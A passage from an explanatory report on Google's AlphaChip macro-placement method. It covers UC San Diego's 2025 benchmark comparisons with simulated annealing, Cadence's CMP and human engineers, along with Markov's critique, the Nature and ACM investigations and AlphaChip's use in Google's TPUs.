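The group also left out of its paper the results for the version of AlphaChip that Google now recommends, which uses DREAMPlace to position the clusters during training. The group tested this version on Ariane, MemPool and the fourfold Ariane at a reviewer's suggestion. The reviewers later advised against including the results, so they appear only in the project's online repository. The omission is odd in a paper meant to assess the updated method, especially as the 2023 paper had predicted that analytical placement would shorten the wires.

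Neither San Diego study includes TPU blocks, because Google keeps them confidential. Google trained its network on 20 of them, so it may well place another TPU block better than it places BlackParrot or MemPool. The San Diego results are good evidence of what an outside company could expect from the released method in 2025, but weaker evidence of how the method performs inside Google, where engineers can pre-train it on earlier versions of the chips they are designing.

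## What the UC San Diego comparison found

In the 2025 tests, AlphaChip's layouts usually had longer wires than those from simulated annealing. On the larger circuits, AlphaChip's layouts were also worse than human layouts by almost every measure. Its timing results were roughly level with annealing's, but it needed more than ten times as much computation.

### The experiment

Cheng and colleagues tested nine cases: Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool Group, each in 45 nm, 12 nm and 7 nm versions. The macro placements came from seven sources. Three were versions of AlphaChip: one trained from scratch, one fine-tuned from Google's network, and one fine-tuned from the group's own network. The group ran that last version only on the Ariane designs because pre-training took so long. The other four sources were simulated annealing, RePlAce, CMP, and human engineers at IBM Research, ETH Zurich and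 UC San Diego.

Cadence's layout program Innovus then finished every layout the same way. It shifted the macros slightly where they broke a rule, added the power grid, and placed the standard cells from scratch. It then built the clock tree, routed all the wires, and made final timing repairs. The figures in Google's *Nature* table were measured after rough routing, so the San Diego figures describe more complete layouts. All the San Diego layouts passed the factory's design rules except those of the 7 nm MemPool, where every placer's layout had some spacing violations around the macros.

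Two details of the set-up favoured AlphaChip. The group used the best layout from all of AlphaChip's training, not the last one. AlphaChip and annealing also worked with clusters of standard cells from a rough placement built on CMP's layout, while RePlAce and the human engineers had no such help.

### The improved annealing

The annealing program runs 80 searches at once. Half start with the macros in a spiral around the edge of the block, and half start with the macros packed in rows from the lower-left corner. Each search shuffles macros of equal size, so no two start from the same layout.

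Each search then makes random changes on the same grid that AlphaChip uses. It swaps two macros, shifts one to a neighbouring cell, moves one a long way or shuffles several, each with a probability of 24%. The remaining 4% of changes flip one macro. The force-directed method occasionally repositions the clusters. Each search makes nearly 48 million changes on Ariane.

The temperature starts at 0.005 and falls steadily to almost zero. At the start, a change that raises the proxy cost by 0.005 has a 37% chance of being accepted. After a tenth of the run, the chance is about 2%.

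At that point the program compares the 80 layouts, keeps the best eight, and copies each of them over nine of the other 72. All 80 searches then continue separately. The program does this nine times, once after each tenth of the run except the last, so a search stuck in a poor layout doesn't waste the rest of its time. The method, called "go with the winners", dates from 1994. At the end, Google's own compiled program scores the 80 layouts, and the best one goes to Innovus.

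The group's 2023 annealing program ran 320 searches that never exchanged layouts. The new one uses a quarter as many processor threads and reached a lower proxy cost on two of the three 45 nm circuits, by up to 26%. The older program's results already had a lower proxy cost than Google's pre-trained network on two of those three circuits. This bears on the comparison's fairness, because the group improved its annealing program but used AlphaChip as Google supplied it.

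### Results across the nine cases

CMP, the commercial placer, produced the shortest finished wires in eight of the nine cases. The exception was the 45 nm Ariane, where annealing's wires were 2% shorter. On the 12 nm BlackParrot, CMP needed 34% less wire than AlphaChip. The age of the CMP version made little difference. Even the 2019 version needed 13% less wire than AlphaChip on the 7 nm Ariane.

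CMP's lead in timing was smaller. It had better TNS than AlphaChip in six cases and worse in three. On the 12 nm BlackParrot, where it saved so much wire, its TNS was more than three times as bad as AlphaChip's.

Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six cases, and AlphaChip had the lowest in the other three, all versions of MemPool. MemPool is the largest of the three circuits, so the group's 12-hour limit on every annealing run left the least time per macro there. AlphaChip trained for about 90 hours or more on each MemPool version. A longer annealing run might have matched AlphaChip's proxy cost, but nobody has published one.

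Annealing produced shorter wires than Google's pre-trained network in seven of the nine cases. The two methods were about even on timing, with annealing achieving better TNS in four cases: the 45 nm MemPool, the 7 nm BlackParrot, and the 12 nm versions of Ariane and MemPool. Cheng and colleagues write that the pre-trained network had better TNS in six cases, but their table gives AlphaChip six wins only if the network trained from scratch replaces the pre-trained one on the 12 nm Ariane.

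The human engineers did best against AlphaChip on the larger circuits. On BlackParrot and MemPool, their layouts beat the pre-trained network's on area, wirelength, power, WNS and TNS in five of six cases. In the sixth, the 45 nm MemPool, they lost only on area, by 0.05%. The results on Ariane were closer. AlphaChip's wires were 14% shorter than the engineers' at 7 nm and 4% shorter at 12 nm, but the engineers had better TNS on both.

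AlphaChip ran with the released code's default settings in these tests, except for the density weight, which Google's engineers had recommended. The results therefore don't measure how well AlphaChip does on TPU blocks when Google's engineers tune it for each one. But CMP also ran on default settings, so tuning might have improved its results too.

The TILOS AI Institute's log records a March 2023 test of the version of AlphaChip that uses DREAMPlace. Its wires were 1% shorter than the ordinary version's on the 45 nm Ariane, but 19% longer on BlackParrot and 7% longer on MemPool. Those were single runs with Google's 2022 code and no pre-training, so they are weak evidence about the current version.

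### BlackParrot at 45 nm

BlackParrot is a four-core processor whose macros come in six different sizes. In this version the clock ticks every 1,300 picoseconds.

| Source of the layout | Wirelength (m) | Power (mW) | WNS (ps) | TNS (ns) | Proxy cost | Running time (hours) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 47.8 | 4,822 | −205 | −1,203 | 1.057 | 56.8 | 19,068 |
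| AlphaChip, Google's network | 33.2 | 4,569 | −230 | −1,487 | 0.970 | 64.0 | 21,507 |
| Annealing | 28.9 | 4,512 | −230 | −3,013 | 0.878 | 11.2 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 26.9 | 4,485 | −191 | −868 | 1.151 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| CMP | 23.1 | 4,429 | −144 | −356 | 1.024 | 0.33 | 2.64 |
| Engineers | 25.9 | 4,470 | −97 | −322 | 1.263 | under 12 | – |

Pre-training helped here, which supports Google's objection to the 2023 study. The layout from Google's pre-trained network has 31% less wire than the one from a network trained from scratch, but still 28% more than the engineers' layout and 43% more than CMP's. On the 7 nm and 12 nm versions of BlackParrot, pre-training reduced wire by 22% and 16%.

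The differences in power are much smaller, because wire length is only one factor in a circuit's power. AlphaChip's layout uses about 3% more power than CMP's.

RePlAce also beat AlphaChip on wirelength, power, WNS and TNS, and took 19 minutes on a single processor thread. It had done much worse in Google's 2021 table. The San Diego group used a version from August 2024, more than four years newer than Google's, so part of the difference may come from improvements to RePlAce.

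Annealing has the lowest proxy cost in the table and by far the worst TNS, while the engineers' layout has the highest proxy cost and the best TNS. Density and congestion make up about 96% of the engineers' proxy cost. The formula penalizes their layout for packing macros closely together, although Innovus routed it without difficulty.

If a GPU again counts as ten CPUs, the pre-trained AlphaChip used 24 times as much computing power as annealing and about 8,000 times as much as CMP. The AlphaChip figure is conservative because it leaves out Google's pre-training and counts only the 256 experience collectors, though the machines had 576 processor threads. Counting every thread would nearly double the figure.

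At Google Cloud's prices in March 2025, the machines used for AlphaChip cost $33.06 an hour and those used for annealing cost $3.21. At those rates, laying out BlackParrot costs about $2,100 with AlphaChip and $36 with annealing. A chip company could easily afford $2,100 per block if the layout were better, but the cost is a serious obstacle for a university group that wants to repeat the experiment dozens of times.

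### Google's own Ariane

Google's public version of Ariane is the only circuit in the study that Google's researchers had chosen. The UC San Diego group inferred from a label in the file and the height of the standard cells that it was a 7 nm TSMC design. The file lacks the timing data that a full layout needs, so the group went no further than placing the standard cells. The wirelengths below are half-perimeter estimates, in metres.

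| Source of the layout | Wirelength: single | Double | Fourfold | Proxy cost: single | Double | Fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 0.96 | 2.91 | failed | 0.772 | 0.876 | failed |
| AlphaChip, Google's network | 0.94 | 1.88 | 3.89 | 0.761 | 0.735 | 0.707 |
| Annealing | 0.80 | 1.62 | 3.42 | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.693 |
| RePlAce | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.73 | 1.219 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
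| CMP | 0.75 | 1.51 | 3.05 | 0.946 | 0.951 | 0.992 |
| Engineers | 0.93 | 1.87 | 3.83 | 1.126 | 1.111 | 1.233 |

Google's published run on the single Ariane had a proxy cost of 0.787. Both of the group's AlphaChip runs did better, which is good evidence that the group had trained the method correctly on this circuit.

Annealing leads AlphaChip on proxy cost in all three versions, but only by 1% to 2%. Repeated runs on another version of Ariane differed by about that much, so a new run could reverse the order. The wirelength gap is far too large for a new run to reverse. Annealing's estimated wirelength is 12% to 14% shorter than AlphaChip's, and CMP's is about 20% shorter.

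The group built the larger versions partly to test a claim by Google's researchers that AlphaChip had placed production blocks with over 500 macros. The fourfold Ariane has 532. To measure how well each method copes with size, the group used this formula:

α(k) = wirelength of the k-fold circuit / (k × wirelength of the single circuit) − 1

A placer could get an α of about zero by repeating its layout of the single circuit in every copy. A positive α therefore means that the placer produced a worse layout than this repetition would have given.

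For the fourfold circuit, α was 0.037 for AlphaChip, 0.064 for annealing, 0.028 for the engineers and −0.022 for RePlAce. The quality of AlphaChip's layouts held up slightly better than annealing's as the circuit grew. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that these tests exposed a weakness in AlphaChip's scalability. The weakness is in its running time, which rose from 55 hours on the single Ariane to 189 on the fourfold one, and in its failure to train from scratch. Annealing took about ten hours on the fourfold circuit. To stay under the 12-hour limit, it made less than a quarter as many changes per macro as on the single one, which may explain why its lead shrank.

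Four copies of one processor are also easier to describe than a real block with 532 different memories, and a network may handle repetition unusually well or badly. The test is a reasonable answer to Google's claim about size, but it can't replace a test on a production block.

### Does a lower proxy cost give a better chip?

To repeat their 2023 test of the proxy cost on a newer process, Cheng and colleagues finished 30 AlphaChip layouts of the 7 nm Ariane and calculated the same rank correlation, Kendall's τ. The calculation takes every possible pair of layouts and checks whether the one with the lower proxy cost also has the better final result:

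τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

τ is 1 if all pairs agree and 0 if half of them do. The table compares the new values with those from the 2023 study.

| Final measure | 45 nm Ariane, 15 layouts (2023) | 7 nm Ariane, 30 layouts (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Wirelength | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Power | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Area | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| WNS | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| TNS | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Thirty layouts make 435 pairs. A τ of 0.40 means that the layout with the lower proxy cost had the shorter wires in about 305 of them. For WNS, it had the better result in about 229, hardly more than half. With 30 unrelated layouts, chance typically produces a τ of about 0.13, positive or negative. The proxy cost's correlations with wirelength and power are therefore probably real, but its correlations with timing are too weak to distinguish from chance. As AlphaChip lowers the proxy cost on this circuit,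 it probably shortens the wires, but timing may improve or worsen.

The proxy cost predicted finished wirelength better than its wirelength term alone did (0.40 against 0.36), so including density and congestion was useful.

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Google's researchers object to the 2023 correlation study's cutoff at a proxy cost of 0.9 and to its use of only one circuit, in an old manufacturing process. They also point out that language models learn by predicting the next word, a noisy signal only weakly related to what people want from them.

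The 2025 study replaced the old process with a 7 nm design kit. Proxy cost was then more strongly linked to wirelength but less strongly linked to worst negative slack (WNS), a measure of timing. The study still excluded layouts with a proxy cost above 1.0, but it covered the range in which AlphaChip has to choose its final layout. In nine repeated runs on the same circuit, the method's final proxy cost was always between 0.93 and 0.97.

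Proxy cost can also be a poor guide to layout quality when it varies widely between layouts. The six layouts of the 45 nm BlackParrot have proxy costs from 0.878 to 1.263. Among the 15 possible pairs, the layout with the lower proxy cost has the worse TNS in 13 and the longer wires in nine. The layout with the lowest proxy cost of all has the worst TNS. This is a small sample, though, and it compares different methods, two of which searched specifically for a low proxy cost.

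The comparison with language models is not very convincing. A language model trains on billions of words, so noise in its training signal tends to average out, and it then answers many different questions. AlphaChip has to produce one layout for each block, and a training signal that predicts timing poorly can spoil that layout.

An experiment in the TILOS AI Institute's log tests the proxy cost more directly than a correlation, which can mislead because layouts differ in many ways at once. The group took six AlphaChip layouts of the 45 nm Ariane and ran them through coordinate descent, an optional step in Google's code that improves a layout by adjusting one macro at a time. The average proxy cost fell by 13%, from 0.842 to 0.735, but the finished wires became only 0.7% shorter and power fell by only 0.3%. Average TNS improved by 6%, though it got worse in two of the six layouts and tripled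 in one of those.

After the 2023 study, the group tripled AlphaChip's training time, with mixed results. On Ariane, the proxy cost improved but the finished layout did not get significantly better. On BlackParrot, the total wire length of the finished layout fell from 36.8 to 30.9 m, with little change in the other measures. The proxy cost may therefore be a useful guide when a layout is poor but much less useful once it is fairly good.

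Google's researchers also cite AutoDMP, NVIDIA's placer. Its developers used similar estimates and found that these did correlate with the final results. The San Diego group's tests suggest that the correlation doesn't hold for Google's formula. AutoDMP's layout of the 45 nm Ariane had a proxy cost of 1.25 by that formula, compared with 0.86 for AlphaChip's, but its finished wires were 23% shorter.

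Later work by other groups has also produced mixed results. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026), which uses a language model to place macros, reports that macro positions with the best estimated wirelength can force the router into detours. Its own layouts had shorter finished wires, although it did not optimize for wirelength. In *See it to Place it* (2026), by contrast, a placer that minimized estimated wirelength also had the shortest finished wires on three of four 45 nm circuits, including BlackParrot, and the best or equal-best TNS on all four. Both papers consider only estimated wirelength, not Google's full formula. Together they suggest that a simple estimate can work well on some circuits and badly on others.

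Annealing minimized the same proxy cost as AlphaChip and got a lower one in six of nine cases, but the proxy cost is a poor guide to chip quality, so this is weak evidence that annealing makes better chips. Measurements of the finished layouts are much better evidence, and in those annealing did better on wirelength but not clearly on timing. CMP and the engineers didn't use Google's formula, and they usually had the best finished layouts on the larger circuits. Part of AlphaChip's problem may therefore be the goal Google set for it rather than reinforcement learning itself.

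### Variation between runs

The main comparison gives one result per method and circuit. To see how much the results depended on chance, the group ran AlphaChip from scratch nine times and annealing ten times on the 7 nm Ariane. The table gives the averages and standard deviations.

| Measure | AlphaChip, from scratch | Annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy cost | 0.949 ± 0.010 | 0.926 ± 0.010 |
| Wirelength (m) | 1.008 ± 0.015 | 0.898 ± 0.005 |
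| WNS (ps) | −136 ± 30 | −105 ± 21 |
| TNS (ns) | −160 ± 88 | −94 ± 33 |

Annealing has a clear advantage in wirelength on this circuit, because its worst run had 8% less wire than AlphaChip's best. Total negative slack (TNS) varied widely, from −60 to −355 ns for AlphaChip and from −37 to −141 ns for annealing.

The −141 is the annealing result in the main comparison, where it lost to the pre-trained AlphaChip's −105, but a typical annealing run would have won. Single TNS results are too unreliable to rank the two methods. In the 2023 study, repeated runs on the 45 nm BlackParrot gave nearly the same average TNS for both methods, though annealing's wires were about 20% shorter.

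The group did not repeat the runs with Google's pre-trained network. The network's single result on the 7 nm Ariane, a proxy cost of 0.950 and 1.015 m of wire, is close to the average for runs trained from scratch. Pre-training might still make the results more consistent, as Google's eight fine-tuning runs in the *Nature* paper suggest, but Google measured only the proxy cost in those runs.

Some of the variation arises before either method places a macro, because hMETIS, the program that groups the standard cells, can produce different clusters each time it runs. When the researchers gave annealing five different sets of clusters for the same circuit, four of the layouts had a WNS of about −100 ps and the fifth had −398 ps. An engineer would notice such a failure and run the program again, but it could badly distort a comparison based on one run.

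The annealing program's results are also easier to reproduce than AlphaChip's. With the same random seed, the program produces identical layouts on different Intel and AMD processors, and outside researchers have replicated its results. AlphaChip sometimes trained successfully and sometimes failed on the same machine, with the same circuit and seed. Researchers who get a poor layout from it therefore can't easily tell whether they made a mistake or had an unlucky run.

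## Markov's critique and the journals' investigations

Igor Markov has made the most detailed public case against the *Nature* paper. He posted a first version, *The False Dawn*, in June 2023. *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), published a revision in November 2024 as *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. He concludes that "errors in conduct, analysis, and reporting" substantially undermine the *Nature* paper's integrity. *Nature* investigated the paper and let it stand with an addendum. The ACM later opened an investigation of Markov's article, and that investigation was still under way in 2026.

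### What the article draws on

Markov ran no new experiments for the article. He calls it a meta-analysis, but he doesn't combine results statistically, as medical researchers do in theirs. He compares what three groups have reported. The first produced the *Nature* paper and released its code, the second wrote the unpublished manuscript *Stronger Baselines*, and the third is the San Diego group. He also uses *Nature*'s peer-review file and the documentation of Google's code. He holds that a claim deserves more trust when groups with no members in common agree on it.

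The principle is sound, but two of these groups are closer than the article suggests. Markov co-wrote *Stronger Baselines*. Kahng, who led the San Diego tests, supervised Markov's doctorate in the 1990s, as Markov disclosed in the preprint. The San Diego group also followed *Stronger Baselines* when it designed its first annealing program. Still, the two groups wrote separate code, and outside researchers have replicated San Diego's later annealing results, so the groups' agreement has some value as evidence. Markov called the two evaluations "independent" in the preprint but "separate" in the published article.

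### What Google left out

Markov lists 16 doubts that he thinks the *Nature* paper should have raised from the start. Seven concern what the paper reports, five concern its techniques, and four concern its baselines.

Markov's complaint about missing information is well supported. *Nature*'s publisher requires authors to make data and code available promptly "without undue qualifications". According to Markov, the peer-review file shows that *Nature* accepted the paper on condition that Google released both. Google later released code, but never the TPU blocks or the annealing program used as a baseline. Markov also objects that the paper promised success on a wide range of optimization problems, which would include finding the shortest route through a set of cities, but tested the method only on chips.

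In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean answer that AlphaChip is "fully open-source". They write that every line of the learning method is public and that Google supplies source code or compiled programs for all the steps before and after it. They add that TF-Agents, a Google team that builds reinforcement-learning software, replicated the *Nature* results twice, first with the original code and then with its own rewritten version, which became the public release.

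Markov calls the claim of a full source-code release "demonstrably false". The two sides are partly talking about different things. Outsiders can run the method, but they would need the TPU blocks to reproduce the paper's main results and the missing program to reproduce its comparison with annealing. The TF-Agents replication supports AlphaChip's own figures but not the baselines, and the replication team works for Google.

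The paper should also have mentioned the initial placement, but Markov makes the omission sound worse than it was. The learning agent was never given the positions from commercial software, yet he writes that Google's researchers used them "to produce" the locations of the macros, which suggests that AlphaChip began with that software's layout. Later tests at UC San Diego also did not confirm the benefit he cites from using these positions.

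Some of Markov's other doubts about reporting are weaker. He writes that the paper offers no evidence of better results for equal running time. But Google gave annealing more processor time per block than it gave AlphaChip's fine-tuning, and annealing did worse for other reasons. He also calls it misleading to claim better timing when the proxy cost doesn't measure timing. But shorter wires tend to speed up signals, so a method can improve timing without measuring it. His better argument is that timing varies so much between runs that one result per block proves little.

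### Techniques and baselines

Markov's doubts about technique are mostly an expert's first impressions. He considers placing macros one at a time a handicap, because annealing can keep revising a layout and analytical placers move many components at once. He also criticizes the coarse grid, the heavy use of computing power, clustering methods more than 20 years old and force-directed placement from the 1980s.

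Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean reply that in most of his criticisms, Markov concludes that the method doesn't work because it doesn't look to him as if it should. That is a fair description of this group of doubts. An old technique can be part of a good program, and annealing, which Markov recommends as a replacement, also dates from the 1980s.

In the San Diego tests, the annealing program used the same grid as AlphaChip and also worked with clusters and force-directed placement, so these features can't explain why AlphaChip's wires were usually longer than annealing's. But they may help explain why both methods usually lost to Cadence's CMP, which places macros and standard cells together.

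Markov's strongest charge is about the baselines. *Stronger Baselines* and the San Diego group both found that a better annealing program usually beat AlphaChip on Google's own proxy cost. Markov adds that the *Nature* paper doesn't give the macros' starting positions for its annealing program, and these can affect the result. The Google authors' direct answer relies on the scripts whose scores they have not published.

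"That Chip Has Sailed," the reply to Markov from AlphaChip's creators, deals mostly with the San Diego group's 2023 study, which it calls the only substantive content in his article. Several of its objections to the study were justified, especially the one about pre-training, so Markov was too confident in relying on it. But when the group met most of those objections in 2025, AlphaChip's layouts still usually had longer wires than those produced by annealing, which supports Markov's conclusion about annealing.

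Markov also complains, in his doubts about baselines, that Google didn't measure how much the final round of annealing improved AlphaChip's finished layouts. The *Nature* paper reports that it shortened the wires by about 1%, too little to change the overall picture.

Markov goes too far when he says it is "safe to conclude that no important achievement occurred". He bases this on evaluations "at multiple chip-design and EDA companies", but the only tests he cites in support are San Diego's. Those tests didn't include TPU blocks, so they can't rule out that AlphaChip improved Google's own chips.

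### Cherry-picking and data leakage

In his conclusions, Markov alleges "multiple variants of cherry-picking", misreporting and probable data leakage in the *Nature* paper. These charges are inferences, because he has not seen Google's training data or its unpublished results.

Markov's charge of cherry-picking starts with the small number of test blocks. His preprint mistakenly gave the number of available blocks as 20, and in the published article he wrote "five blocks out of many more available" instead. Google's authors reply that he never describes any form of cherry-picking. That isn't quite right, since he does point to the selection of blocks, but he has no evidence of how Google made it. An outsider can't tell whether Google chose the five blocks at random or because AlphaChip did well on them.

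Markov suspects data leakage, which means that a system has seen its test questions, or something very like them, during training. He bases this on the 2022 paper by Summer Yue and colleagues at Google. As he reads it, pre-training on a variety of TPU blocks made AlphaChip faster but did not improve its layouts, while pre-training on earlier versions of the same circuit improved them somewhat. If he is right, the gains in the *Nature* paper might have come from training on blocks that closely resembled the test blocks.

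In the body of the article, Markov writes that training and testing on similar designs "could be" a serious flaw. In the conclusions he calls leakage "likely", though he has presented no new evidence for it. Google's authors deny it, and the *Nature* paper describes the test blocks as unseen, but blocks of successive TPUs may still be much alike. Learning from such blocks would be a legitimate advantage for a company that designs a similar chip every year or two, and would weaken only the claim that the method carries over to other kinds of circuit. Pre-training on TPU blocks also helped on Ariane, a quite different processor, which is some evidence against Markov's suspicion.

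Markov raises the same worry about the pre-trained network that Google released in 2024. Google did not publish the training data, so he argues that any circuit used to test the network might have been part of its training, which would make AlphaChip look better than it is. But leakage can't explain why this network usually did worse than annealing on wirelength in San Diego's tests.

Markov also has to explain why Google would put an inferior method's layouts into its chips. He suggests "dogfooding", using a company's own products even when better ones exist, perhaps on blocks that don't limit the chip's speed. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean call this "absurd on its face", because the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project and matters far more to Google than a research paper. They say it took them a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts. Both sides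 are arguing from what a company would plausibly do, and Markov offers no evidence that Google did this.

The weakest part of the article is its use of Chatterjee's fraud allegations. Markov writes that they "still stand", but they were unproven when the lawsuit settled, months before the article appeared.

### Who had a stake in the answer

Markov worked at Meta when he posted the preprint, and his biography there mentioned an earlier job at Synopsys, a major seller of chip-design software. By the time the article came out, he was working for Synopsys again, and the article didn't mention it. This is a competing interest, because AlphaChip is free and Synopsys sells software for the same kind of work. But the commercial program Markov praises most comes from Cadence, a competitor of Synopsys. A Synopsys executive, Shankar Krishnamoorthy, later told Google's authors that Markov's writings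 did not represent the company's views.

Markov's failure to say that he had co-written *Stronger Baselines* is more serious. In the article, he treats the manuscript as a separate check on Google's claims, describes the team behind it as including "highly cited experts", and thanks its authors for their "hard work and dedication to science". Readers had no way of knowing that he was one of them, and the leaked manuscript doesn't list its authors.

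Kahng's interests were easier to see, but he had several roles. He had helped develop RePlAce, and he reviewed the *Nature* paper and wrote the accompanying commentary before he led the tests that contradicted the paper. Bias in favour of RePlAce does not explain this sequence well, since he first welcomed a paper in which RePlAce did badly. But a reviewer who has changed his mind in public may want to show that he was right to do so.

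Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean were defending their own work and their employer's technology. Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google in August 2022, were back at Google DeepMind by 2024, and have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, a company that uses AI to design chips. Their stake is at least as large as Markov's, but readers can allow for theirs because their names are on both the *Nature* paper and the reply.

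*Communications of the ACM* was not a detached observer either. Its news report on the addendum, *Updates Spark Uproar*, quotes Markov as a former University of Michigan professor without mentioning his job at Synopsys. It also quotes Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, who calls Google's claims "hype of research". The report doesn't mention that Vardi was a senior editor of the magazine.

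### Nature's note and addendum

*Nature* was looking into the paper by March 2023, according to The Register's *Google's claims of super-human AI chip layout back under the microscope* (2023). On 20 September 2023 it added an editor's note warning that the performance claims "have been called into question" and that an investigation was under way. Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reports that the journal retracted Kahng's commentary the next day. According to the retraction notice, new information about Google's methods had changed his assessment.

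The retraction withdrew Kahng's endorsement but was not a finding against the paper. Google said it had "thoroughly vetted" the work and stood by it. *Nature* told Retraction Watch that it couldn't discuss the details of the concerns while assessing them.

The note stayed in place for about a year. In late September 2024 *Nature* removed it without a public explanation and published an addendum by the paper's authors, dated 26 September.

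Google's side is the source of what is known about the journal's reasoning. According to *That Chip Has Sailed*, *Nature* carried out a second round of peer review and finished its investigation in April 2024. The paper quotes a private message from Karl Ziemelis, the journal's chief physical sciences editor, who recommended an addendum instead of a correction because "there is little that actually needs correcting".

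If the quotation is representative, *Nature* found no grounds for retracting the paper or making a substantial correction. But Google's authors claim more than this when they write that the journal found Markov's concerns "entirely without merit". Some of those concerns were about missing details, and the addendum supplied some of those details. *Nature* also finished its inquiry almost a year before the San Diego group announced its tests of Google's pre-trained network, so it couldn't have considered those tests.

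The addendum named the method AlphaChip and disclosed that Google had used an initial placement when preparing the netlist. It also reported a test in which leaving out this placement did no harm. Google released the pre-trained network the same day. According to Google DeepMind, the addendum said more about the method "and its impact on the field of chip design".

It did not include the training data, the TPU blocks or the code for the original annealing program, and it did not compare AlphaChip with other methods on public circuits. The new test covered a single confidential block, and a reader commenting on the magazine's news report pointed out that the block was unusually easy. It had 4 to 12 times less wire than the blocks in the *Nature* paper and a density of only about 24%. With so much free space, even a mediocre method might have found a good layout. The test supports Google's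 claim about the initial placement only weakly, although San Diego's 2025 results also support it.

Google's authors saw the addendum as upholding their work. Markov called it a "nothing burger" and wrote that it addressed none of his major concerns. Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, said much the same to Communications of the ACM and offered his own comparison. Across 18 chips, AlphaChip's layouts averaged 35% more wire than RePlAce's, and annealing's averaged 17% more than RePlAce's. RePlAce's wires were therefore 26% shorter than AlphaChip's, close to the result in *Stronger Baselines*. But Madden took the AlphaChip figures from San Diego's runs of the earlier public code, so they don't measure the newly released network's performance.

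Markov cited running times for macro placement of 32.31 hours for Google's code, 12.5 hours for annealing and 0.05 hours (three minutes) for Cadence's program. These figures also came from San Diego's earlier tests, which did not use pre-training. Despite his remark about hype, Vardi said that nobody could call Google's claims wrong, but that Google could have published results on public benchmarks. When the magazine asked Google and DeepMind for such results, they didn't provide any.

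### The ACM's investigation

Dean, Goldie and Mirhoseini also complained to *Communications of the ACM*, which printed their letter in December 2024 under *Is It Math or CS?*, a headline taken from an unrelated debate on the same letters page. They objected to Markov not disclosing his job and co-authorship, repeated their criticisms of the San Diego study, and wrote that the article belonged on "the scrapheap". They blamed failures in the magazine's editing and peer review.

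James Larus, the editor-in-chief, acknowledged "two minor issues" and had both corrected online. Larus said Markov had not fully identified his affiliation because he had done the work before joining Synopsys and it had no connection with the company. The reference to *Stronger Baselines*, which Markov co-authored, had omitted his name because the magazine shortens long author lists to the first name and "et al." The article's reviewers had seen the full list.

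This answers the accusation in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Markov had left his own name out of the reference. It doesn't explain why he never mentions in the article that he helped write one of its main sources. An attentive reader could have found this out from a full reference, but Markov should have stated it where he presented the manuscript as a separate evaluation. The omission was more than "minor" because his argument depends on agreement between separate groups.

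Larus invited Dean and his colleagues to submit an article setting out their technical arguments against Markov. He wrote that open controversy helps scientists decide for themselves which side is right.

The ACM has since placed an expression of concern on Markov's article, announcing an investigation into its "content and transparency of disclosure". Publishers use such notices to warn readers while they look into a problem, so it is not a verdict, and it doesn't identify any claim as false. The notice was still there in 2026, and the ACM had not announced a result. Even if the ACM retracted the article for poor disclosure, the San Diego measurements would be unaffected, because they don't depend on it.

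### What the journals can decide

Editors can determine whether authors declared their interests and described their methods adequately. With access to Google's records, they could also check that the figures in the *Nature* table match Google's measurements. These checks would not show whether a better annealing program or a current commercial placer would have beaten AlphaChip on the same TPU blocks.

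Someone would have to run the programs to find that out. Madden told Communications of the ACM in 2023 that companies in his field normally get around the problem of secrecy by testing whatever they like in private and comparing their methods on public circuits. Google could also let outside experts run competing programs on the five original blocks under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the scores. Neither *Nature* nor Google has reported such a test.

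## Use in Google's TPUs and other chips

Outsiders can't run AlphaChip on TPU blocks, so what they know about its performance there comes from Google. The company has published the number of AlphaChip layouts in four of its chips, the average reduction in wire length for its TPUs, and a comparison with human layouts on 37 blocks. These figures are good evidence that AlphaChip often produced better layouts than Google's engineers, but much weaker evidence that it beats simulated annealing or a current commercial placer.

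### Four chips

The counts and dates below come from *That Chip Has Sailed*. The percentages for the v5e and Trillium, Google's sixth-generation TPU, come from The Decoder and compare AlphaChip's layouts with those of the TPU team's engineers.

| Chip | Date | AlphaChip layouts | Average reduction in wirelength |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | Taped out August 2020 | 10 | 3.2% |
| TPU v5p | Taped out September 2021 | 15 | Between 3.2% and 6.2% |
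| Trillium | Taped out October 2022 | 25 | 6.2% |
| Axion | Adopted March 2024 | 7 | Not published |

Google DeepMind shows the v5p's reduction as a bar in a chart. The reduction should fall between those of the other two chips, because Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean write that AlphaChip's margin over human experts grew with each generation.

They also call the three TPUs "additional" generations, apparently meaning in addition to the one in the *Nature* paper. At least one of them, the v5e, probably isn't additional. Google taped it out ten months before the paper appeared, and the paper's authors had told Kahng during peer review that the method went into the TPU v5.

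Axion is Google's first general-purpose data-centre processor based on designs from Arm. In September 2020 Goldie wrote to colleagues that the team had no evidence on whether AlphaChip worked beyond TPU blocks. The seven AlphaChip layouts in Axion are some evidence that it does. Google's authors add that other Alphabet chips contain AlphaChip layouts but that they can't yet disclose which.

Google also used AlphaChip for Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU. In *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU*, a post on Google's blog, Marini (2025) credits the method with "superior layouts" for the last three TPU generations but gives no block counts or percentages. Three is the right number if the v5e and v5p count as one generation. TechBriefly's *Google details Ironwood TPU for large scale inference* (2025) reports that Google used AI on Ironwood's arithmetic circuits as well as its floor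 plans.

The eighth generation followed in April 2026, and Google had four versions of it by November (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). Ironwood still appears to be the newest TPU Google has publicly linked to AlphaChip.

### What the counts leave out

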